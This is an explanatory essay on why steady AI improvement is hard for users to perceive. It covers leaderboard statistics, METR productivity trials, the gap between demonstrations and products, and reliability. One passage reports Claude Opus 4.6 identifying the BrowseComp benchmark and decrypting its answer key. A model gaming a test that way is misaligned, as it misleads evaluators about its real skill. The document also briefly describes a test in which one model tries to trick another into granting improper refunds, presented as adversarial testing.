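Suppose a model answers 97% of someone's everyday questions well, and its successor raises the log-odds of a good answer by one unit. The success rate rises to 98.9%. At 50 questions a week, the person goes from about three poor answers a fortnight to about one. The same improvement would raise the success rate on a harder kind of request from 30% to 54%, which would be easy to notice, but only for people who make such requests.

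Improvement can also go unnoticed where models still fail too often. In *Are better models better?*, Evans describes asking ChatGPT in early 2025 how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. The model got it wrong, even after Evans supplied the census document and said where in it to look. Someone who did not know the answer would have had to redo the research to tell whether the model's figure was right. If a new model were right 80% of the time instead of 60%, a careful user would still have to check every figure and would save no time. By contrast, users can quickly spot and fix mistakes in a draft email or an idea for dinner, which is partly why models became useful for such things first.

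### Free products and paid agents

Some people judge AI by products that lag far behind the best ones. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, described two groups who were talking past each other. Many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and formed their view of AI from its mistakes. Others paid for coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code, used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, and found the year's progress staggering. Karpathy thought both groups were accurately describing what they had seen, because OpenAI's voice mode would fumble very simple questions while its best agent for paying users spent an hour successfully reorganizing an entire code base.

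The voice mode is a good example because its age is easy to miss. The programmer Willison (2026) points out that people might assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which made it a model of GPT-4o's generation, two years old by then. A person who tried it every month would have correctly concluded that it was not improving.

Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. Wildeford estimated in August 2025 that 12 to 14 million of its 700 million weekly users paid, or about 2%, and understood that free accounts didn't get GPT-5's extended thinking. Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the share who don't pay at 90% or more. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans suspects this is a polite way of saying that many people can't find a use for the product on an average day.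 Both could be true. Either way, someone who opens a chatbot twice a week is unlikely to notice which model it uses.

People who skip several models get all the gains at once when they receive a new one, so being behind does not by itself make each step small. For this reason, Wildeford expected GPT-5 to be a much bigger improvement for free users than for experts. A better explanation is Karpathy's other observation, that recent progress has been greatest in technical fields, where a program can check a model's attempts during training and where business customers pay the most. Someone who pays for the best model but asks it only for advice and help with letters has seen less of this progress than a programmer has.

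### How many comparisons it takes to notice

Even side by side, two models can be hard to tell apart. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, is a website where a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Its leaderboard turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give the expected score of a model that leads another by Δ points, with a tie as half a win:

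expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A model with a 30-point Elo lead over another is expected to win 54.3% of the votes between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how these ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a voter prefers one model to another equal the difference between their strengths. The Elo scale multiplies these strengths by about 174, so a 30-point lead is a difference of only 0.17 in log-odds.

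If one model truly wins 54.3% of comparisons with another, one person would need to make roughly 520 comparisons to have about an even chance of detecting the difference. If the models were equally good, the share of n comparisons that either one won would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. By the usual convention, a result is distinguishable from chance when it lies at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. With a true share of 54.3%, the average result reaches that threshold at n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.043)², or roughly 520, but about half of all results fall below the average.

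| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Comparisons for a 50% chance of detecting the lead | Comparisons for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 | about 9,500 |
| 30 | 54.3% | about 520 | about 1,060 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 | about 100 |

Someone making five careful comparisons a day would need 15 weeks to make 520, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 11 weeks. Few people make such comparisons anyway. Most people compare this week's answers with their memory of last month's answers to different questions, which is a much weaker test.

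A small lead on a chat leaderboard can also hide a large difference in ability. Suppose two models split the votes evenly on the easiest 90% of requests, and the stronger model wins 90% of the votes on the hardest 10%. It then wins 54% of all votes, which is a lead of about 28 Elo points. Voters who send mostly easy requests will see two nearly equal models, even though one is far better at difficult requests.

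Wildeford blames the voters, comparing them to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one, and discounts GPT-5's slight lead over Google's Gemini on the leaderboard. Interconnects, by contrast, treated GPT-5's first place in every category as one of the clearest signs of progress. Data from Chatbot Arena give some reason to trust the voters. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of unchanged models at least 20 points apart and found that the stronger one won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner. That share held steady from January to August 2024, so voters were not losing their ability to tell those models apart. The data end a year before GPT-5's release, so they can't show whether voters find stronger models harder to rank.

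### Rising demands

People ask more of better models. If a model's ability rises by one log-odds unit while the difficulty of a person's requests rises by 0.8, the log-odds of success rise by only 0.2. A person who was getting good results 70% of the time now gets them 74% of the time, although the rate would have been 86% with the old requests. To have even a 50% chance of detecting the change from 70% to 74% in ordinary use, the person would need to record the results of almost 1,000 requests to each model.

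Evidence that requests are getting harder is mixed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed conversations with two chatbots over time. Among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, messages per conversation and the linguistic complexity of those messages both rose by about half, and people attempted increasingly complex tasks. These increases were mostly absent from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The share of tasks completed rose slightly in both groups.

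Requests can become harder without looking harder when people leave more for the model to work out. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT requests from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all taken from publicly shared conversations. The later requests were more indirect and fragmentary. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the wanted action to leaving the model to infer it. A model that handles a vague request as well as its predecessor handled a precise one has improved, but the user gets the same result with less typing.

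Standards can rise too, even for the same request. Chen and colleagues tested this with about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, when it should have stayed roughly level if people judged by a fixed standard. That is a large increase, since the share averaged 17.1% across all pairs over the whole period. Among the 14 pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

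Harder questions from visitors explain little of the trend. Controls for language, subject and seven markers of difficulty barely reduced it, and on easy, single-message English requests it was still 1.30 points a month. A change in who was voting does not explain it either, since the same voters (as far as a network address can identify a person) became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, presumably because they had used better models elsewhere. Voters were not harsher right after a round with a strong model, so the effect seems to build up slowly with experience.

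On Chatbot Arena as a whole, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often, 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Their demands had risen fast enough to cancel the entire improvement, more than the 80% assumed in the example above.

Visitors to such a site are unusually interested in AI, so the general public's standards may have risen more slowly. It is also unclear from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting faults. Either way, a model that stays the same will seem to get worse, and users may accuse its developer of secretly weakening it. Developers do sometimes change a model under an unchanged name. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found that the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT behaved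 differently.

### Lags and gradual release

Companies finish models before they release them, but this delay affects the size of the steps customers see only if it varies. If every model came out exactly four months after it was finished, customers would see the same series of improvements, four months later.

GPT-4 seemed like such a large step partly because the public got it only a few months after ChatGPT. Obsolete reports that the technology behind ChatGPT was already nearly a year old when OpenAI launched it, and that the company already had a far more capable model. As competitors appeared, companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, which spread the progress over many small releases. According to Obsolete, another release is unlikely to seem like as big a jump as GPT-4 did unless AI starts to automate AI research.

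An early announcement can spread a single advance over several events. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, and its results far exceeded observers' expectations. Wildeford recalls the eventual release as slow and underwhelming by comparison. Anthropic's Claude Mythos also reached the public in stages. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, the US government placed it under export controls that in effect banned it. Customers got it back only on 1 July 2026, 12 weeks after Anthropic had announced Mythos (Willison, 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*).

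OpenAI also keeps its steps small deliberately, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In a March 2024 interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "AI and surprise don't go together", according to the summary in *Iterative Deployment*. The company aims to release improved models regularly so that institutions and policymakers have time to adapt, instead of working in secret until a major milestone. *Obsolete* argues that the policy may defeat its own purpose. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did alert the world, but the public now shrugs off each small improvement, and some officials in Washington took GPT-5 as evidence that they could worry less. If people judge the pace of progress by the latest release, a series of small releases will leave them poorly prepared for the total change.

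### Whether users' impressions can be trusted

In 2025, METR compared developers' impressions of how fast they worked with the time their tasks actually took (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of those who used it worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

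Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These were experts on large, mature projects with strict quality standards, where an AI had less to add than in most programming. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is of no use in other settings or that later models would have the same effect. The finding about perception is harder to dismiss, because after weeks of using the tools on their own work, professionals misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong. An error that large would hide the difference between one release and the next.

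The developers overrated AI, though, which does not explain why people underrate each improvement. Someone who overrates every model by the same amount will still judge the difference between two models correctly. The trial did not include a comparison between an old model and a new one, so it shows that impressions are unreliable in general, but not that people underrate progress.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI saved time.

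METR considers even these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without it. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed the work where AI helped most, and METR thinks it probably understates the benefit. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may have added to the problem. The estimates may also be less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

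These developers' reluctance to work without AI is stronger evidence than an opinion, because they gave up paid work. It still doesn't prove that they were faster. People may prefer AI because it makes the work less tiring, and the developers in the first trial also believed it was saving them time.

In surveys, workers say that AI is helping them more over time. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027, looking ahead. That is a perceived increase of 54% in the first year and an expected increase of only 25% in the second. METR doubts that the gains are as large as reported. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported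 at least tenfold gains. It could see finished work from two of them and judged that both were exaggerating.

### The threshold of usefulness

For some programmers, the steps in 2025 and 2026 were large. In October 2025, Karpathy called AI agents useless. About three months later, The Decoder reported that he was writing code mostly by describing it in English and thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

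Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dates the change to the November 2025 releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Willison describes both as incremental improvements on earlier models, but writes that a model occasionally "crosses an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was by then nine months old, but Willison had not used it daily because correcting it took too much effort. With Opus 4.5, its output was usually right.

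Simple arithmetic shows how a steady improvement can produce such a line. Suppose a job takes a person T minutes by hand, and that giving it to an agent costs c minutes for writing the request and checking the result. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person does the job by hand whenever it fails, the expected time is:

time with agent = c + (1 − p) × T

Delegating a job to an agent saves time only if p, the agent's chance of success, is greater than c/T, where c is the time spent on instructions and checking and T is the time the person would take to do the job. For an hour's job with 30 minutes of instructions and checking, the threshold is 50%. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, delegating takes 66 minutes on average, because the person has to do the job themselves when the agent fails. A sensible person therefore does not use the agent, and an improvement from 10%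 to 40% has no effect on their day. At 60% the expected time is 54 minutes and the person starts to delegate, and at 90% it is 36 minutes.

The formula also shows how the developers in METR's first trial could have been slower while feeling faster. Someone who believed the agent succeeded 60% of the time, when the true rate was 40%, would expect to save six minutes on each job but would actually lose six. Near the threshold, even a moderate misjudgment of the success rate can lead someone to mistake lost time for saved time. METR did not establish that this happened, and it found evidence for five contributing factors.

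The threshold differs between jobs and between people. It is low where checking is quick, as with code that has good tests, and high for something like Evans's census figure, where checking means redoing all the work. Most people crossed it for drafting emails years ago and have had only small gains on that task since. A programmer may have crossed it in November 2025, and someone who needs reliable figures may not have crossed it yet. A steady rise in ability can therefore seem abrupt to one person in the same month that another sees no change.

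Dates based on personal experience are also approximate. People tend to discover that a model has crossed their threshold only when they next try the task, and Willison recalls that many programmers spent the December holidays experimenting with the tools released in November. This may be why Karpathy puts the change in December. The stream of releases didn't make the change any easier to see at the time, because by Willison's count the "best" model changed five times in November alone (*The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, 2026).

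Willison has since identified two more such points. The first came with Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, when models became able to solve most problems by persistence if given a goal and suitable tools. The second came in September and October, when they became good at three-dimensional modelling and game design. In September, Willison was still telling audiences that making a game fun was a human skill. Then Opus 5.5, told that a game wasn't fun enough, spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and the result was deeply entertaining. Two weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Willison was getting more done than ever but still could not decide whether it was another turning point or an incremental improvement.

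## What a capability demonstration shows and what it leaves out

A demonstration reports one attempt, or a few, out of the many that a model could make. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's early contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof", and the phrase fits any single success. The success shows that some model, with some setup, did the task at least once, but not how often the model would repeat it or what each attempt costs.

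### What a few attempts can establish

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Someone who tries 50 times and publishes the best result will therefore nearly always have a success to show. The same is true with a model that has a 90% success rate, so viewers can hardly tell the two models apart from the published result. The better model is 18 times as likely to succeed in a single attempt announced in advance, but only 1.08 times as likely to produce at least one success in 50 attempts.

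A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A model with a 90% success rate succeeds five times in a row 59% of the time. After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model that fails that often has a 5% chance of such a run. The table gives this upper limit, at 95% confidence, for runs of other lengths.

| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
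|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The same arithmetic applies to failures. One failure in a single attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. Someone who asks 50 questions in search of a mistake has a 92% chance of finding at least one, even if the model fails on only 5% of questions.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that lacks a fact needed for one task may fail at it every time, yet succeed every time at a similar task that doesn't require that fact. Fifty attempts at one task are therefore weak evidence about performance on other tasks, however precisely they measure performance on that one.

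A success can also be real without showing the ability that viewers credit to the model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web-search test called BrowseComp, flagged a question as possibly artificial, identified the benchmark it came from, and decrypted the answer key. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, rightly considers this impressive, but a correct answer obtained that way is not evidence of skill at finding obscure facts.

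### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so readers can calculate a success rate of about 9%.

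That rate counts partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% of the 372 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The model would most likely have failed on a problem picked at random from the 4,000, but someone who read only the best of these papers might think it could solve almost any open problem.

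OpenAI's previous collection, in August 2026, contained ten results from an internal version of Astra. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, pointed out that the company had not said how many problems the model had failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500, which would make the success rate 2%. The number of results grew 37-fold between August and October. If the rumour is right, much of that growth came from trying eight times as many problems, and the success rate rose less than fivefold. Even then, the comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differed.

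Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per solution. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. If the model did try 500 problems and spent as much on each failure as on each success, the total cost was $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation each, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Counting failures at the same price raises this to between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for an advance on an open research problem.

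Averages obscure exceptions such as the most celebrated October result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, then still an open conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI did not use the standard procedure to obtain it, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. The company released its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help the model had with the others.

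Even when we know how many problems a model attempted, a small sample leaves its success rate uncertain. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten. Expert feedback suggested that at least five were correct, though one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded at the time that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. The challenge tested February's models, and the October manuscripts came from a different model only eight months later.

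### Ten thousand agents and one solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and the question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the system found the proof.

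On 1 September OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and several others. It asked separate groups to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. It also assigned easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered the Euler question in about 50 hours. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect the groups' best ideas and share them. Midway through, they switched to a further-trained version of the model. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes solution after 88 hours.

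So the demonstrated system included researchers who chose where to concentrate its effort. OpenAI had started on all the open Millennium problems and solved one, but it took agents off the others before they had made a comparable attempt. The demonstration therefore gives no useful success rate, because the unsolved problems can't fairly be counted as failures.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, and the whole effort about 300 billion. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

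The October release showed that the model could be useful for research without being run in enormous numbers, which the September result had left open. For almost every October result, a single agent worked from a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took between one and 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes solution in September took 130 billion, at least 6,500 times as many, but 10,000 agents shared that work, using an average of 13 million tokens each. An average October result therefore took about as many tokens as one agent used in September. Most of the October problems were probably easier than Navier–Stokes, so this doesn't mean that one agent could have solved it.

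Outsiders also can't tell exactly what the model had learned beforehand. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using OpenAI's tools on closely related problems. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The effort also began after a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Even a vague report that a problem can be solved makes spending millions of dollars on it a better bet.

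### The o3 that OpenAI demonstrated and the o3 it sold

OpenAI's December 2024 demonstration of o3 included results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The o3 preview scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark and ran the tests.

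The o3 that customers received in April 2025 scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives several reasons why it scored lower than the preview. The released o3 was a different model, tuned by OpenAI for chat and product use, and it had less computation per answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but did not train the released model on them directly. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference mattered, because ARC Prize never tested a preview without that training.

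When ARC Prize tested the released model at its high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize left the 82% figure off its leaderboard because answers to easy puzzles tended to come back first. Counting the missing answers as failures would have given about 30%. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* later reported 60.8%, so treating the first 37 answers as typical would have overestimated the model's score by 21 points.

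The preview's cost was uncertain too. OpenAI never sold it, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost from other models' prices. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* that the estimate for the 1,024-attempt version had risen from about $3,000 per puzzle to $30,000. ARC Prize now puts it at $4,560, and the six-attempt version at $26. A person would do a puzzle for about $5, and the released model's high setting cost about 50 cents per puzzle.

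The preview was a poor guide to the product. Customers who expected 87.5% got a model in April 2025 that scored about 61% at best. The preview was a much better guide to later models, because by March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring nearly 100% on the same benchmark, according to Kirgis.

### Elicitation: getting more from the same model

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can already do, through prompts, tools, more attempts or more computation per answer. It leaves the weights unchanged, so results can improve long after training ends. An early survey by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), covered such techniques along with some that involve small amounts of additional training. Most improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a twentyfold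 increase.

Repeated sampling is the simplest method. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave an open model from DeepSeek up to 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% when one success in 250 attempts was enough. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. They didn't because the model had some chance on many faults and almost none on the rest.

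This works well only if something can pick out the good attempt. Software has tests and formal mathematics has proof checkers. Elsewhere, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 25 attempts is right 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues found that voting stopped helping after several hundred attempts.

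The o3 preview shows how quickly the returns from more attempts diminish. Both versions averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, but the more expensive one made about 170 times as many attempts. That raised the log-odds of success by 0.81, the same gain as going from an 80% success rate to 90%.

Models can do more when they reason for longer. The small model o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 42% at medium, and ARC Prize later recorded 58.7% at high. Changing that one setting from low to high raised the score by 1.68 log-odds units. Models can also reason for longer than they used to. Willison quoted an OpenAI researcher who said in the summer of 2025 that o1 reasoned for seconds, the company's Deep Research tool for minutes, and its new mathematical olympiad model for hours.

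Tools help in another way, by moving work to a program that does it better. A model that often makes mistakes in long multiplication can write a line of code and read the result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents could run code and consult a stored copy of the internet. They could also message each other, and exchanged 2.7 million messages on that problem.

For these reasons, a published failure or a low score gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. METR made this point in November 2024 about a comparison between agents and engineers on machine-learning tasks. The best agents beat well over a third of the engineers at eight hours of work, and METR strongly expected better elicitation to raise their results, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*. An impressive score, however, often overstates what customers can get from a model, because the company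 chose the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind it, and the product may offer none of them at a price customers would pay.

### Failures that spread

The best-known failures of language models involve very easy questions. For a long time many chatbots could not count the r's in "strawberry", partly because a model receives text as tokens, not separate letters, and must learn each token's spelling from other text. A person who can't count three letters probably can't do algebra, but for a model the two abilities are nearly unrelated. *Obsolete* notes that models went from 2% to 25% on FrontierMath within months, while ordinary users were still seeing this failure.

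In early 2026, people shared a question in which someone wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Several well-known chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Walking is the sensible choice in thousands of similar questions about short distances, and the models gave the answer that usually fits.

People share such failures because they are surprising, which makes them a very unrepresentative sample. The original failure on "strawberry", for example, was weak evidence that models were bad at mathematics. Such questions are also poor tests of later models, because once a question is famous, its answer appears in articles and forum posts that may become training text, and developers can deliberately correct the model's answer. A later model's success on "strawberry" is therefore weak evidence that models have got better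 at spelling.

A set of similar questions is more informative, especially if the answers are private. SimpleBench asks about everyday situations with a catch, such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes. Kirgis reports that advanced high-school students score about 75%. OpenAI's o1 scored about half that, even though it could do graduate-level mathematics. By March 2026, about a year and a half later, the first models had reached roughly human level. Kirgis warns that companies can optimise for this sort of test in ways that don't carry over to other tasks. Even so, the o1-era failures on trick questions were a bad basis for predicting how models would perform in 2026.

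Models still behaved oddly in individual cases. Kirgis describes one in which Opus 4.6 worked out how to play tic-tac-toe with a user on an online whiteboard by sending commands to the whiteboard's software, and then lost the game. The model would look brilliant or hopeless depending on which half of that story someone shared. A manager deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know both halves and roughly how often each happens.

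### From a good demonstration to a dependable product

In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called the work that remains after a good demonstration a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. The second nine means 99% and the third 99.9%, and Karpathy claims that each nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla's self-driving team had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

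This is almost the same as saying that progress is steady in log-odds. A success rate of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, 99% has 4.60 and 99.9% has 6.91, so each extra nine adds 2.3 or 2.4 units. We can use this scale to estimate how far a demonstration is from a product. Going from a 5% success rate, which is enough for an impressive video, to 99.9% takes 9.85 units. OpenAI's research agents gained 1.05 units in seven months on two-to-four-hour tasks, and at that pace the full gain would take about five and a half years. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose by 6.65 units in 14 months, and at that pace it would take 21 months. Neither pace will necessarily hold at very high success rates, where rare and unfamiliar situations cause more of the failures.

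How reliable a product needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does. Zabihi (2025), who runs a company that sells security software for AI agents, quotes Karpathy's remark that in some fields "the demo is very easy, but the product is very hard", with self-driving as the main example. Mathematics is close to the opposite extreme. OpenAI's model made no headway on about nine in ten of its problems, but a failed proof harms nobody and a proof checker or referee can discard it, so mathematicians can use the first verified result without waiting for the model to become more reliable.

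Programming lies in between. Two months after the interview, coding agents reached the point where, as Karpathy later put it, they "basically work". This is consistent with the march of nines if a programmer reviews the code and runs tests, because one nine (90% reliability) or even less can then be enough to save time. Unsupervised agents need to be more reliable. If three tasks in sequence each have a 50% chance of success, all three succeed only 12.5% of the time, which is why Kirgis considers a 50% time horizon of six hours nearly useless in practice. With an 80% chance per task, all three succeed 51% of the time, and with 99%, they succeed 97% of the time.

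Average accuracy can also hide whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a set of tasks. The first always completes the same 70% and always fails at the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A user can learn which tasks the first agent completes and rely on it for those. The second agent has only a 17% chance of completing a given task five times in a row, and the user can't learn to predict which attempts will fail.

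Kirgis, Stephan Rabanser and others at Princeton measured this difference by running agents repeatedly on the same tasks. Newer models were far more accurate than older ones, but only somewhat more consistent in whether they succeeded, and hardly more consistent in the steps they took or the cost of each run. Someone who watches one impressive run therefore learns less about the next run than the rise in accuracy suggests.

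An unreliable agent is much easier to use if it can flag its likely errors, because a company can send those cases to a person. The Princeton researchers asked models to rate their own confidence after each attempt at a test of reasoning and web search. Older models were overconfident at every confidence level. GPT-5.4 was underconfident, and when it reported 25% confidence it was right about 75% of the time. Underconfidence is safer, but it would send people a lot of work that the model had already done correctly.

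Kirgis also reports that more capable models had higher hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience test, which lets models decline to answer. The rate is the share of non-correct responses in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so it can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 50%. If its successor gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 67%, even though it gives a third fewer wrong answers. The finding is a concern for products that depend on a model declining questions it can't answer correctly, but it does not mean that better models give more wrong answers overall.

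Dependability did improve in some respects. Kirgis ran a simulated customer-service test in which one model tried to trick another into granting exceptions to company policy. Earlier models were easy to fool, but the four newest were never fooled. Kirgis cautions that human customers would try very different strategies. Even against the same strategies, a model that resisted in all of 100 test conversations could still have a true failure rate of 3%. A company handling 100,000 such attempts a year would then have to plan for as many as 3,000 improper refunds or discounts.

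## Why smooth training curves can produce sudden abilities

A developer can often forecast how well a large model will predict text before training it. Forecasting which tasks the model will be able to do is much harder, even though both depend on the same training run. Models can get steadily better at predicting text for years while still failing at a long task, then become able to do it within a few months.

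### Pretraining loss and the scaling law

Pretraining loss is the penalty L that pretraining reduces, measured on text kept out of training. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that this loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks, though it tracks people's sense of a model's usefulness surprisingly well.

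A loss of L means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L). On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. The typical probabilities are therefore 37%, 40% and 47%. These differences seem small compared with the jump from chatbot to research mathematician, but probabilities multiply over a passage. For 100 tokens of average difficulty, the model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 3.3 million times (e^15) as high as GPT-4 does.

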